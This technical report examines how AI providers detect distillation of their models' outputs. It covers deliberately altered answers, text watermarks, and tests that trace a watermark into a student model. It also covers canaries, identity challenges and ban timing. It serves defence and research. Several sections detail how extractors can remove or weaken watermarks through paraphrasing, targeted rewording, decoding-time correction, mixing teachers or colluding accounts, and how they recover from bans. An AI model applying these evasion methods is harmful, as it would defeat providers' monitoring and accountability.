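An extractor is less likely to notice altered answers than a ban. A banned proxy network moves to new accounts within hours, but one that still gets plausible answers has no reason to move. Its operator keeps paying for requests, and the developer may spend weeks training on bad data before discovering the problem. Extractors who only suspect that answers are altered could still have to spend more on checking them.

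A few wrong answers probably wouldn't do much harm to a student model trained on them. In the s1 experiment, nearly half of the training answers were wrong and the student still improved greatly. Those were ordinary mistakes by Gemini, often with sensible reasoning behind them, and deliberately misleading answers might hurt more. But they would have to mislead consistently, which makes them harder to hide.

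The agencies report that Chinese developers run sophisticated quality tests on the outputs they collect to detect such countermeasures. Much of this checking is normal practice. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* describes a public competition to improve a model's reasoning in which strong teams checked each training trace and rejected or repaired the flawed ones. NVIDIA recommends solvers, unit tests and human review for this. These checks will also catch altered solutions to mathematics and programming problems, even if the developer only wants better data.

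Detecting that a provider is altering answers takes even less work. If it makes a share a of its answers wrong, an extractor who includes k questions with known answers will see at least one unexpected error with probability

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

If 5% of answers are altered, a test of 100 questions with known answers has a 99.4% chance of including at least one altered answer. A single error is weak evidence, since models make mistakes anyway, but an error rate well above the model's usual one would be clear after a few hundred questions. Essays and advice are harder to check, so alterations there could go unnoticed for longer. Answers that stay correct but explain less would also pass these tests, though a student model can still learn something from them.

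The worst problem with altering answers is the harm to customers whom the provider wrongly suspects. In the earlier example of a million accounts, about two thirds of the flagged ones belonged to honest customers. Those customers would notice a ban and could appeal it, but they wouldn't know that their answers had been altered. A programmer might then build on faulty code, and a researcher might publish an inaccurate test score for the model.

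In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini of the security company Hacktron make a similar complaint about safety restrictions. They write that a model that openly refuses security work is at least transparent, while one that quietly gets worse leaves them guessing about the cause. They don't show that a provider degraded answers on purpose, but their reaction suggests how customers would respond if one did. Customers who know that a provider secretly alters some answers have reason to wonder whether any bad answer they get was altered.

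Deliberately wrong answers can reach ordinary users even if Anthropic identifies the extractor correctly, because Moonshot and the proxy networks also passed Claude's answers on to their users. Someone who asked Kimi about a medicine could have received a wrong answer that Anthropic meant for Moonshot.

A provider could limit the harm by withholding reasoning summaries from suspected accounts without changing the answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with R1, doing so removed most of Qwen's gain on JEEBench, but it made much less difference when the extractor had a strong model to help synthesise traces. A wrongly suspected customer would still get correct answers, would notice the missing summaries, and could ask for them back.

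## How a text watermark is planted and detected

Giving wrong answers can harm honest customers, so a provider may prefer to keep its answers correct and mark them so it can recognise them later. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers don't notice but a detector can find with a secret key. If the provider obtains a data set that someone has published or sold, the watermark can show that the provider's model wrote the text, even if nobody knows which accounts collected it.

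### Choosing the next token

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which often contains 50,000 tokens or more. It then draws each token from the resulting probabilities, where the probability of token k is proportional to exp(lₖ) and lₖ is its logit.

When a language model writes, several tokens would often work equally well as the next one. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that can continue with "overcast" or "grey". An ordinary system picks one using a random number, while a watermarking system lets a secret key influence the choice in a way the key's holder can check afterwards.

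### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a simple way to plant a watermark. Before each token, the software combines the key with the preceding token to get a seed for a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. The software adds a small bonus δ to the logit of every green token, then draws the next token as usual. The split changes with each preceding token, so the same word can be green in one place and red in another.

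With δ = 2, the bonus multiplies the odds of a green token by e², or about 7.4. If the green tokens together had a 50% chance, the bonus raises it to 88%. But if one red token was the only sensible choice and had a 99.9% chance, the chance of a green token rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%.

The detector repeats the splits and counts the green tokens, for which it needs the key but not the model. Text written without the key should contain a share of about γ. For G green tokens among T, the test calculates

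z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)),

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the expected one. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, half of all tokens are green, and the detector counts 130. Then z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2. Unmarked text would score this high about once in 100,000 passages. In a passage of 800 tokens with the same 65% green share, z would be 8.5, because the excess grows with T while the standard deviation grows only with √T.

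Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small open model write about 500 passages of 200 tokens each, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and 98.4% scored above the detection threshold of z = 4. The passages that scored lower were mostly predictable text, such as text the model had memorised.

Repetition can cause false alarms. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an unmarked article about him will contain the same green token dozens of times. The detector can avoid this by counting each pair of tokens only once.

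### SynthID-Text and its tournaments

The green list makes some words more likely overall, which can affect quality. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text avoids this with a method called tournament sampling. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

The software computes a seed from the key and the last four tokens, then uses it to assign every token in the vocabulary a random score of 0 or 1 for each round. In a three-round tournament, it draws eight candidates from the model's usual probabilities, so a likely token can appear several times. It pairs them up at random, and the candidate with the higher score for that round wins, with ties broken at random. The four winners meet in the second round and the last two in the third, and the final winner becomes the next token.

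A single round with two candidates shows why this leaves the overall probabilities unchanged. Suppose the model gives "overcast" 60% and "grey" 40%.

| Score of "overcast" | Score of "grey" | Chance that "overcast" wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 84% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% |

The four cases are equally likely, and the average chance is still 60%. But 62% of the time the winner has a score of 1, compared with 50% for text written without the key. The detector averages the scores of all tokens over all rounds and checks whether the result is above 50%.

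Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds. Each round uses up some of the available randomness, so later rounds add less evidence. Watermarking made text generation with Google's open model Gemma 7B take 0.57% longer.

Google also tested the watermark on live traffic. It sent some Gemini requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared users' ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, neither statistically significant. The ratings came only from users who chose to give them, and they could miss a small loss of quality in specialised work. In a controlled comparison of answers to 3,000 questions, raters also saw no significant difference.

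The watermark makes different answers to the same question somewhat more alike. This might make the extra answers slightly less useful to an extractor who asks each question sixteen times, as Guha and colleagues did.

### Text with few plausible alternatives

A watermark needs choices to work with. In one round of a tournament, the winner's expected score is

½ + ¼(1 − Σ pₖ²),

where pₖ is the probability of token k. The sum Σ pₖ² is the chance that both candidates are the same token, in which case the key has nothing to decide. With probabilities of 60% and 40%, the expected score is 0.62, and a one-round detector would need about 280 tokens to reach z = 4. With 99% and 1%, the expected score is 0.505, and it would need about 160,000. If the model is certain, no amount of text is enough.

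Exact answers and code are harder to watermark because the model has fewer suitable choices for the next token. Anthropic explains that the watermark has no effect after "2 + 2 =" because only one continuation is right. Code generally carries less of the watermark than prose, though comments allow more choice of wording. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can make a model's answers less varied.

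The disclosed campaigns mostly targeted code and reasoning, so extractors' data may carry less of the watermark signal than ordinary chat. But extractors collect a lot of data. At the 10,000 tokens per exchange assumed earlier, 160,000 tokens is only 16 exchanges. Coding sessions would require more, because successive exchanges repeat much of the same text and repeated passages add no new evidence.

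### Which providers watermark text

Text watermarking spread in 2026 because of European law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The rules took effect on 2 August, with a transition period until 2 December for systems already on the market.

| Provider | Where it says it marks text | Who can check text for the mark |
|---|---|---|
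| Anthropic | worldwide, in its apps, its API and cloud partners' services | eligible organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; optional in the API | approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google | Gemini's app and website | no public tool for text from the hosted API |

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. By December 2026, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 watermarked models, many from before August. Customers can't turn the watermark off, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). But it may be unreliable in six older models when customers change the settings that control randomness. One of these models is Opus 4.6, whose reasoning Alibaba allegedly harvested.

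Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* reports that OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, is off by default in the API. An extractor who collects answers there can leave it off. OpenAI had reason to be cautious, since almost 30% of ChatGPT users in an earlier company survey said they would use the service less if it watermarked text. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

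Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, before the law required it. Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* confirms that this includes text from the Gemini app and website. Google told customers on its developer forum that they have no public way to check text from the hosted API for a watermark.

Anthropic and OpenAI present their watermarks as a way to comply with the AI Act, not as a defence against distillation. The Commission's guidelines exclude source code, which would matter a great deal to a provider trying to trace training data. The accompanying code of practice doesn't require marks on free-form text under 200 tokens.

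### Testing for a watermark without the key

In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to confirm Anthropic's claim from outside the company. The published test asks a model to copy a short sentence and then choose one of four words. If the model's preferred word changes with the text just before it, the model may be using a watermark. Desyatirikov ran ten versions of this test on Claude Fable 5.1 and found no sign of a watermark.

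This didn't rule out a watermark. SynthID-Text usually skips a sequence of tokens it has already marked, to avoid repetitive text. In experiments on an open model, Desyatirikov showed that if the software also treats the prompt as text already seen, it doesn't mark the sequence copied from the prompt, which is the text being tested. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works this way.

A redesigned test did find a shift in Fable's choices and none in two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some versions of the text than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rule Desyatirikov had set beforehand. An unmarked open model also showed an equally large shift. Anthropic later added watermarks to those two Claude models, and one of them developed a similar shift without refusals, which was better evidence.

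If Anthropic announced that it had found its watermark in a competitor's data, outsiders couldn't confirm this without access to the detector. An extractor who rewrote the data to remove the watermark couldn't easily check whether the rewriting had worked without that access, either.

### Editing, paraphrase and translation

The most detailed recent measurements come from OpenAI's tests of textGrain. Search Engine Journal reports the English results, and Lupa.cz's *Nevymahatelné nařízení EU* reports the results for other European languages. The detector's target false positive rate was 1%.

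| Text | Share detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens, subjects such as psychology | about 80% |
| 400 tokens, subjects such as psychology | about 95% |
| 400 tokens, separate editing test, before editing | about 92% |
| The same, with synonyms for 10% of words | 66% |
| The same, with synonyms for 25% of words | 17% |
| Other European languages, unedited | 42–69% |

Detection rates were much lower for mathematics than for psychology. According to Lupa.cz, OpenAI says substantial rewording or translation reliably removes the mark. Anthropic warns that heavy editing, paraphrasing and translation can make its watermark undetectable.

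Replacing a few words with synonyms can badly damage a watermark because each token's mark also depends on the tokens before it, as Desmarais explains in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*. If the seed uses the last four tokens, a token keeps its mark only when it and those four are all unchanged. Changing 10% of tokens at random leaves 59% of the marks intact (0.9⁵), and changing 25% leaves 24%.

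A watermark can remain detectable after many edits if the text is long enough. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a passage of 1,000 tokens in which every token is green and an editor who knows the lists changes 200 of them. Each change can turn at most two tokens red, so at least 600 stay green and z is at least 6.3. This example is favourable to detection because the watermark never picks a red token and the seed depends on only one previous token.

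textGrain may need more text than other schemes when the model has few alternatives. Its developers wanted to preserve variety, so they limited how much of the model's unpredictability the key can use. They measure unpredictability by entropy, as in the earlier test for round-the-clock activity, and let the key determine at most a chosen share β of it. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, studied what this design costs. Let ε be the share of tokens whose marks survive editing, and Δ the total probability of all tokens other than the most likely one. In the basic version of textGrain, the length of text needed for detection grows roughly as

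1 / (ε²Δ²),

while for two earlier kinds of watermark it grows as 1 / (ε²Δ). If Δ is 1%, textGrain needs about 100 times as much text, ignoring constant factors. The proof concerns very long texts, however, and OpenAI reports that textGrain did at least as well as the other methods in its own tests, including SynthID-Text.

Even a 17% detection rate is useful to a provider that has found a large data set. Among 1,000 unrelated passages edited that heavily, the detector would flag about 170, compared with about 10 among 1,000 unmarked passages. Replacing some words might therefore keep a single student's essay from being flagged, but it wouldn't disguise a bulk collection.

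Paraphrasing the whole text removes a watermark more effectively than editing parts of it, and an extractor can do this with its own model for little more than the cost of computing. Using the provider's model would be a mistake because the new text would also be watermarked. A translation by Claude, for example, carries Claude's watermark because Claude generates every word.

### Forged watermarks

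Someone can also produce watermarked text whose ideas aren't Claude's. The easiest way is to ask Claude to translate or rewrite a person's article. Anthropic's detector would then correctly find that Claude had processed the text. An editor could also reverse the meaning of a marked answer by changing a few words, and most of the watermark would survive.

To forge a mark without using the model, an attacker must learn part of the pattern. The attacker would collect many marked answers, find words that follow certain phrases unusually often, and use those words in new text. A bulk extractor already has these answers. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences, so the attacker could learn the pattern only for common phrases.

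Dathathri and colleagues list stealing and forging watermarks among the weaknesses of methods like theirs. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* reports that researchers have forged such watermarks in some cases. Nobody seems to have published how often forgery succeeds against the watermarks providers now use. Until someone does, a developer accused on the basis of a watermark could plausibly claim that somebody else planted the watermarked text. The developer could also have collected the text innocently from public web pages.

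### A key for each account

If the provider uses one key for all customers, a watermark can show that text came from the provider's model but not who collected it. The provider could instead give each account its own key and test a suspicious data set against every key.

Testing more keys produces more false matches. With a million accounts, the passage with 130 green tokens out of 200 would match about 11 unrelated accounts by chance. To keep the risk of any false match at 1 in 100,000, the provider would have to raise the threshold from z = 4.2 to about 6.7, or 148 green tokens out of 200. It could also write an account number into the text. *Advancing Beyond Identification* (2023) proposes watermarks that carry such a message to trace misuse to a customer. A million account numbers need 20 binary digits, so a 200-token passage has only ten tokens for each digit.

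Tracing text to a fraudulent account reveals only a false name, but the provider might find watermarks from thousands of accounts in one data set. That would be strong evidence that the same developer had obtained all their answers, even if the accounts shared no payment card or address. Some of the account holders could still be innocent if the developer bought resold transcripts, as SenseTime did.

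Accounts working together can weaken the evidence. Suppose five accounts ask the same question, and the extractor builds a 200-token answer from 40 tokens of each reply. If 65% of each account's tokens are green under its own key, each key gives a z of about 0.85. Text drawn equally from c accounts has to be c² times as long to give the same score as text from one account, so with five accounts it takes 5,000 tokens to match the score of 200 tokens from one. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) designs watermarks that can still identify a user when a limited number collude, but the disclosed campaigns used thousands of accounts.

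An extractor who pools complete answers gains much less protection, because each long answer still carries one account's mark and the provider can test the answers separately. Splicing parts of several replies into one answer would hide the marks better, but it could also make the reasoning incoherent and therefore poor training material.

Customers may dislike a watermark that identifies their account in everything the model writes for them. *Advancing Beyond Identification* responds that the provider learns nothing unless a user publishes the text, often in a place that already identifies them, but this is less reassuring for someone who publishes anonymously. Anthropic says its watermark contains no information about a user, organisation or chat, and OpenAI's detector doesn't reveal who generated a text. Using a separate key for each account would also make it harder to find a trace of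 the watermark in a student model trained on answers pooled from many accounts, because each key favours different words.

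## Tracing a watermark in a model trained on the outputs

Developers rarely publish their training data, so a provider will usually have only the finished student model to examine. A watermark can still help, because a student trained on watermarked text learns a faint version of its pattern. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues call this effect radioactivity and describe how to test for it in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024).

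### How a student picks up the pattern

In the earlier example of a one-round tournament, the watermark raises the chance of "overcast" from 60% to 84% whenever "overcast" has the higher score. The key and the last few tokens, called the window, determine the scores. While the provider keeps the same key, "overcast" has the same advantage every time that window recurs, and a student that sees this often enough learns a probability closer to 84%. Students learn green lists the same way, since a given window always produces the same list.

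The student has to learn each window separately, because the words favoured after one window don't predict those favoured after another. Much of what it later writes follows windows it rarely or never saw in training. If a provider just ran its ordinary watermark detector on the student's answers, this unaffected text would hide the signal.

### The test, step by step

The provider starts with watermarked text from the teacher that resembles what the student may have trained on. If it has the student's weights, it feeds this text to the student and records which token the student predicts at each position. This recreates the contexts in which the watermark influenced the teacher. With only API access, the provider has to prompt the student and keep only the tokens in its answers that follow windows of tokens common in the teacher's watermarked text.

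Next, the provider scores each combination of window and next token only once. It also skips any window that already appears in watermarked text within the student's context, because the student could copy the next token from there.

Suppose N tokens remain and G of them are green. The p-value is the probability that a student with no trace of the watermark would produce at least G green tokens:

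p = Σ C(N, j) · γʲ · (1−γ)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over j from G to N,

where γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. A large N makes even a tiny preference visible. If γ is 25% and the provider scores 225,000 tokens, a green share of 25.4% already gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁵.

The formula is valid only if the provider has discarded the repeats, which matter even more here than in a single text because the test scores many more tokens. When Sander and colleagues left the repeats in, the API test gave students that had never trained on watermarked text an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, a false positive. Discarding the repeats raised the average to 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

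In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote 100,000 instructions with answers. The team then trained an older Llama model of the same size on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked examples. The table shows the p-values by the share of watermarked examples and by what the provider had access to.

| Access to the student | Provider kept the exchanges used in training | Provider has no record of them |
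|---|---|---|
| Weights | below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% watermarked | below 10⁻⁵ with 5% watermarked |
| API only | below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% watermarked | below 10⁻⁵ with at least 10% watermarked |

In a fine-tuning set of 800,000 examples, 5% would be 40,000 answers. The API test took roughly 10,000 requests, so a provider would have to query its competitor's service fairly heavily to run it.

A provider that records its traffic seldom knows which exchanges an extractor trained on, but narrowing them down makes the test much more sensitive. With 5% of the student model's training data watermarked and access to its weights, the p-value was around 10⁻⁶ when the student had trained on one in a thousand of the recorded texts, around 10⁻¹⁶ for one in twenty, and below 10⁻³⁰ for one in ten. A provider that has linked a campaign's accounts can test with their exchanges instead of all its traffic.

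### Which watermarks students learn

In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether a student model learns a watermark well enough for it to be detected in a single 200-token passage. They trained Llama 2 on 640,000 watermarked passages. The median p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when the watermark's green list depended on one preceding token, but 0.1 when it depended on two, which is too weak to be useful.

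Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found the same decline even when they scored a million tokens at a time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from Zhipu's GLM-4-9B.

| Preceding tokens in the window | Green list, median p-value | SynthID-Text, median p-value |
|---|---|---|
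| 0 | below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1 | below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000 windows of one token but 2.5 billion windows of two. As windows get longer, each one appears less often in the student's training data, and more of the student's output follows windows that never appeared there.

This is a problem for tracing Claude's outputs, because the published version of SynthID-Text uses four preceding tokens. If Anthropic's version does the same, an API test that counts tokens may well find nothing. Sander and colleagues tried a four-token green list and got only weak evidence from 30,000 tokens (a p-value of about 0.04), even though all the training text was watermarked. A provider could shorten the window to make tracing easier, but Gu and colleagues note that short windows can make the teacher's text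 more repetitive.

### Removing the watermark

Pan and colleagues also tested three ways to remove an inherited watermark. The first paraphrases all the training text with another model. The second does the same, but first estimates which words the watermark favours and steers the paraphrase away from them. The third leaves the training text unchanged and corrects for the estimated pattern whenever the student generates text. The table shows results for one-token windows and 30,000 scored tokens. MT-Bench rates chat answers out of 10, and the student scored 2.64 before distillation.

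| Removal method | Green list, p-value | Green list, MT-Bench | SynthID-Text, p-value | SynthID-Text, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 4.24 |
| Plain paraphrase | 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 | 0.015 | 3.05 |
| Targeted paraphrase | 0.74 | 2.94 | 0.45 | 2.84 |
| Correction while writing | 0.012 | 4.02 | 0.044 | 4.12 |

Targeted paraphrasing removed the watermark but also removed about four fifths of what the student had gained from distillation. A large developer could probably keep more of that gain, since its own models would paraphrase more accurately than the older tool used here. The correction barely reduced the student's skill and took under four hours to prepare on eight Nvidia chips, compared with more than 30 for paraphrasing.

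However, the correction works only while the developer controls how the student model generates text. The watermark is still in the weights, so if the developer publishes them, as companies like Moonshot do, a provider can run the model without the correction.

An extractor can also weaken a watermark unintentionally by mixing outputs from different models. When half the training text came from a teacher with a green-list watermark and half from one with SynthID-Text, the p-value for the green list rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹, and the p-value for SynthID-Text rose from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003. Adding more teachers with different keys made detection even harder, while the student's skill stayed about the same. The American agencies accuse several developers of collecting from more than one provider, which would have this effect.

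The study used one teacher model and two small student models, so the results could differ for larger models. Pan did the work as an intern at Zhipu, which Anthropic later accused of distillation, so knowledge of these methods evidently extends beyond the providers.

### Newer watermarks and tests

Some recent watermarks are designed partly for tracing. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe one from Meta in which the key gives each possible next token v a random-looking number Rᵥ between 0 and 1. If pᵥ is the token's usual probability, the software picks the token with the largest value of

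Rᵥ^(1/pᵥ).

This method selects each token with its usual probability when averaged over many keys. But with a single key, the same prompt would always get the same answer, so TextSeal switches randomly between two keys.

The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematical reasoning traces watermarked with TextSeal, SynthID-Text or a third method, all with three-token windows. They detected all three watermarks, with a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ for TextSeal. SynthID-Text was not detectable in Pan's experiment, which used two-token windows. The team could probably detect it because they had both the student's weights and its exact training text. The watermark didn't seem to harm the student, which solved 79.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 75.5% for one trained on unmarked traces.

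*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, presents a test for students available only through an API. The test uses a small separate model as a probe instead of counting favoured tokens. For each answer from the student, the researchers calculate the gradient, the direction in which the probe's parameters would move if it trained on that answer. They average these gradients, then do the same for text the teacher generates under the real key and under 999 decoy keys.

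All these gradients are similar at first because all the text is about mathematics. The team therefore removes the directions that unrelated models share and measures how closely the student's remaining gradient aligns with each key's. If the student learned the watermark, the real key should match better than the decoys. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well) / (1 + number of decoys),

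so the lowest possible result with 999 decoys is 0.001.

The researchers tried this on 1,200 student models with up to 8.2 billion parameters. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of students when the watermark used one-token windows and 45% when it used three-token windows, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the older token-counting test. In a smaller experiment with SynthID-Text and three-token windows, the new test detected 78% of students and the old one 4%.

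The new test still needs a lot of watermarked training data, and it did no better than chance when at most 10% of the traces were watermarked. It also works better when the test questions resemble the training problems. At a false positive rate of 1%, with three-token windows, it detected 83% of student models when the questions came from the same collection as the training problems, 10% with simpler school mathematics, and 1% with general chat. A provider could choose better questions if it knew what the suspected accounts had asked for.

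Further training can hide the watermark from an API test even if the developer isn't trying to remove it. After additional fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning examples, the new test detected only 1% of students at the same false positive rate, which is no better than chance. A test that used the weights and original training traces still detected 95%. This helps explain why Gu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning removed the watermark from a student's writing, while in 2024 Sander and colleagues, who had the weights, found that the p-value rose only from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. After reinforcement learning, at least 93% of students were still detectable through the API.

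Chang and colleagues also found that rewriting the teacher's traces before training can hide the watermark from an API test. *Asking Back* (2026) tries to avoid this by marking how the teacher behaves in a conversation instead of which words it uses. In tests with 63 student models, those based on Google's Gemma reproduced the behaviour at 88.9% of the teacher's level, those based on OLMo at 80.9%, and those based on Qwen at 45.2%. After automatic paraphrasing, retention ranged from 21% to 112%. However, the paraphrasing wasn't directed at the behaviour, and an extractor who noticed it could delete the examples that showed it.

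### Planted examples, names and writing style

A provider can also plant a canary, an unusual example that it later looks for in the student. For instance, it could give a random six-digit postcode in answer to a question about an invented town. An unrelated model would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the same number.

Ma and colleagues propose a subtler version, in which the provider rewrites reasoning traces so that a student trained on them learns a signature that can be detected by asking it questions. For a small number ε, a student trained on the rewritten traces should show the signature with probability at least 1 − ε, and a student trained on the original traces should show it with probability at most ε. The rewriting should also barely reduce the accuracy of the teacher and the student.

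Planting a different canary in each suspected group of accounts could show the provider which accounts supplied the data. But the extractor may filter out strange examples, and a student model may not memorize one example among 800,000. Planting more canaries makes the extractor more likely to notice them and gives odd answers to a larger number of honest customers. If any recipient posts a canary online, other developers can collect it along with the web page.

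Asking a model its name takes much less work than tracing a watermark, but the answer is weak evidence of how the developer got the teacher's text, as with Kimi K3. A developer can also delete the teacher's name from the training data, so a student that gives its own name may still have learned from Claude.

A student model's writing style may also help identify its teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to pick a student's teacher from a list of candidates, using tasks such as summarisation and question answering. Shared phrases alone were unreliable, but grammatical patterns, such as an adjective followed by a noun and then a preposition, worked better. If the real teacher isn't on the list, such a classifier may choose the most similar candidate. It could also confuse two teachers that learned from each other's outputs or from the same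 web pages.

### What a positive result proves

Public web data is the main alternative explanation for a watermark in a student model. Customers publish some of Claude's watermarked text, and other developers collect it when they download web pages for training. People hired to write training examples may also use a chatbot without telling the developer. A student model could therefore inherit Claude's watermark even if its developer never opened an account.

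A tiny p-value rules out chance but not these routes. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of students trained on harvested exchanges test positive, and so do 20% of those trained only on public data. A positive result then multiplies the odds of harvesting by 4.5, however small the p-value is. The provider could estimate the 20% rate by testing recent models from developers it doesn't suspect. A trace found only in the narrow subjects a campaign asked about would be stronger evidence, since public pages are less likely to contain much watermarked text on those subjects.

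Gu and colleagues trained a student model on the watermarked answers of a model that refused harmful requests. The student complied with 71% of such requests, and the watermark was still detectable in its harmful answers, with a median p-value of 0.002. They conclude that a watermark shouldn't be used to blame a particular model for a text. A model that a third developer trained on this student's answers might also inherit some of the watermark, even if that developer never used the original teacher.

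API tests have a further problem when a developer forwards requests to another company's model. If Moonshot passed on watermarked answers from Claude, for example, those answers would carry the full mark. That would be good evidence of forwarding but would not show whether Kimi was trained on Claude's outputs.

Tracing a watermark can't help much with the campaigns against Claude that have published dates, because they ended by July and Anthropic began watermarking in August. For those campaigns, Anthropic could try membership inference, which tests whether a student model predicts particular texts unusually well. According to Sander and colleagues, this can give p-values as low as 10⁻³⁰ without a watermark, but only if the provider has the student's weights and knows exactly which texts the student was trained on.

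By the time a test can detect the watermark, the student has already learned the skill, and if its weights are public, other people may already have copies. The result also doesn't show who opened the accounts. If the trace is strongest for exchanges from one group of accounts, the developer probably obtained those exchanges, but it could have bought them, as SenseTime did. The provider still needs payment, login or network records to connect the developer to the fraud.

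## Bans, identity challenges and shared intelligence

A provider that finds a campaign while it is still running can stop the collection instead of looking for traces in a finished model. It can refuse individual requests, slow an account down, demand proof of identity or ban the account. It can also leave the account open and watch until it knows the whole network and who runs it. These responses differ in how much output they keep from being collected, how much they reveal to the extractor, and how badly they hurt innocent customers.

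### From refused requests to bans

Refusing a request is the mildest response, since an honest customer loses only one answer and can rephrase the question. But an extractor immediately learns which requests get through. The developer that sent Claude 12,000 test requests used this information to choose the techniques for its larger campaign.

Slowing an account limits the losses while the provider investigates. An account running at a tenth of its usual speed yields a tenth as much, and its operator may assume the servers are busy. Slowing does little against accounts that send few requests, like those that forwarded Moonshot's, which averaged only six a day each.

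An identity challenge lets honest customers clear themselves. Anthropic can require identification when it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the classifier flagged 4,750 fraudulent accounts and 9,950 honest ones. If 95% of the honest customers pass an identity check and only 10% of the fraudsters do (both figures are invented), the provider bans about 4,280 fraudulent accounts and 500 honest ones, so 90% of its bans are correct, compared with 32% if it banned every flagged account.

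The other 475 fraudulent accounts now have a verified identity, which makes them look less suspicious later. The challenge also warns the operator, who can use the account heavily until the deadline unless the provider lowers the account's limits first.

A provider can also ban an account for a breach that is easier to prove than distillation. In May 2026, Anthropic used its regional limits to ban researchers who were studying venoms and toxins with Claude, after its classifiers had let most of their work through.

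### Banning early or waiting

At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, each day of delay gives the extractor nearly 3 million more exchanges, which is a strong reason to ban accounts as soon as the evidence is good enough. But bans can also help the operator guess what the provider is looking for, for example if accounts with one prompt template disappear while similar accounts with another survive. Game companies have the same problem with cheating software, and Valve, which runs the Steam game store, delays bans so that cheaters can't easily tell what exposed them.

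Waiting gives the provider time to find the extractor's reserve accounts and to gather evidence of who runs them. Whether this is worth the losses depends on how long the extractor takes to recover. The example below assumes a campaign that collects 640,000 exchanges a day, Alibaba's average according to Anthropic's June letter. The other figures are invented.

| Strategy | Collection before each ban | Recovery time | Share of time spent collecting | Exchanges in three weeks |
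|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban at once | 1 day | 6 hours | 80% | 10.9 million |
| Wait, then ban the whole network | 7 days | 14 days | 33% | 4.5 million |
| Wait, but miss a reserve pool | 7 days | 6 hours | 97% | 13.1 million |

In the first week, waiting lets the extractor collect about 800,000 more exchanges than an immediate ban would. By the end of the third week, waiting has prevented the extraction of over 6 million, but only if the ban removes the whole network. If the provider misses a reserve pool, waiting is the worst choice. Waiting is also hard to justify against a new extractor, who could collect a full fine-tuning set in a day and a half.

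A provider can reduce how much is extracted while it watches accounts by slowing them down. At a tenth of the speed, the operator collects 448,000 exchanges during a week of observation instead of 4.5 million, though an operator who notices may move the traffic elsewhere.

Outsiders can't easily tell which strategy a provider chose. OpenAI had stopped the July campaign by the 28th, three days after the spike. Johnson writes that OpenAI first spotted the activity on 1 July, which would mean it watched for almost four weeks. In its post, OpenAI writes only that the earliest activity it observed took place in the first week of July, so it may have found those requests in its records later.

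### How quickly extractors recover

Published reports suggest that operators can recover quickly from bans. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) notes that after Anthropic banned accounts in the campaigns it disclosed in February, others replaced them within hours. Alibaba's quick move to a second pool fits this pattern, as does the automatic route switching that the NSA, CISA and FBI describe.

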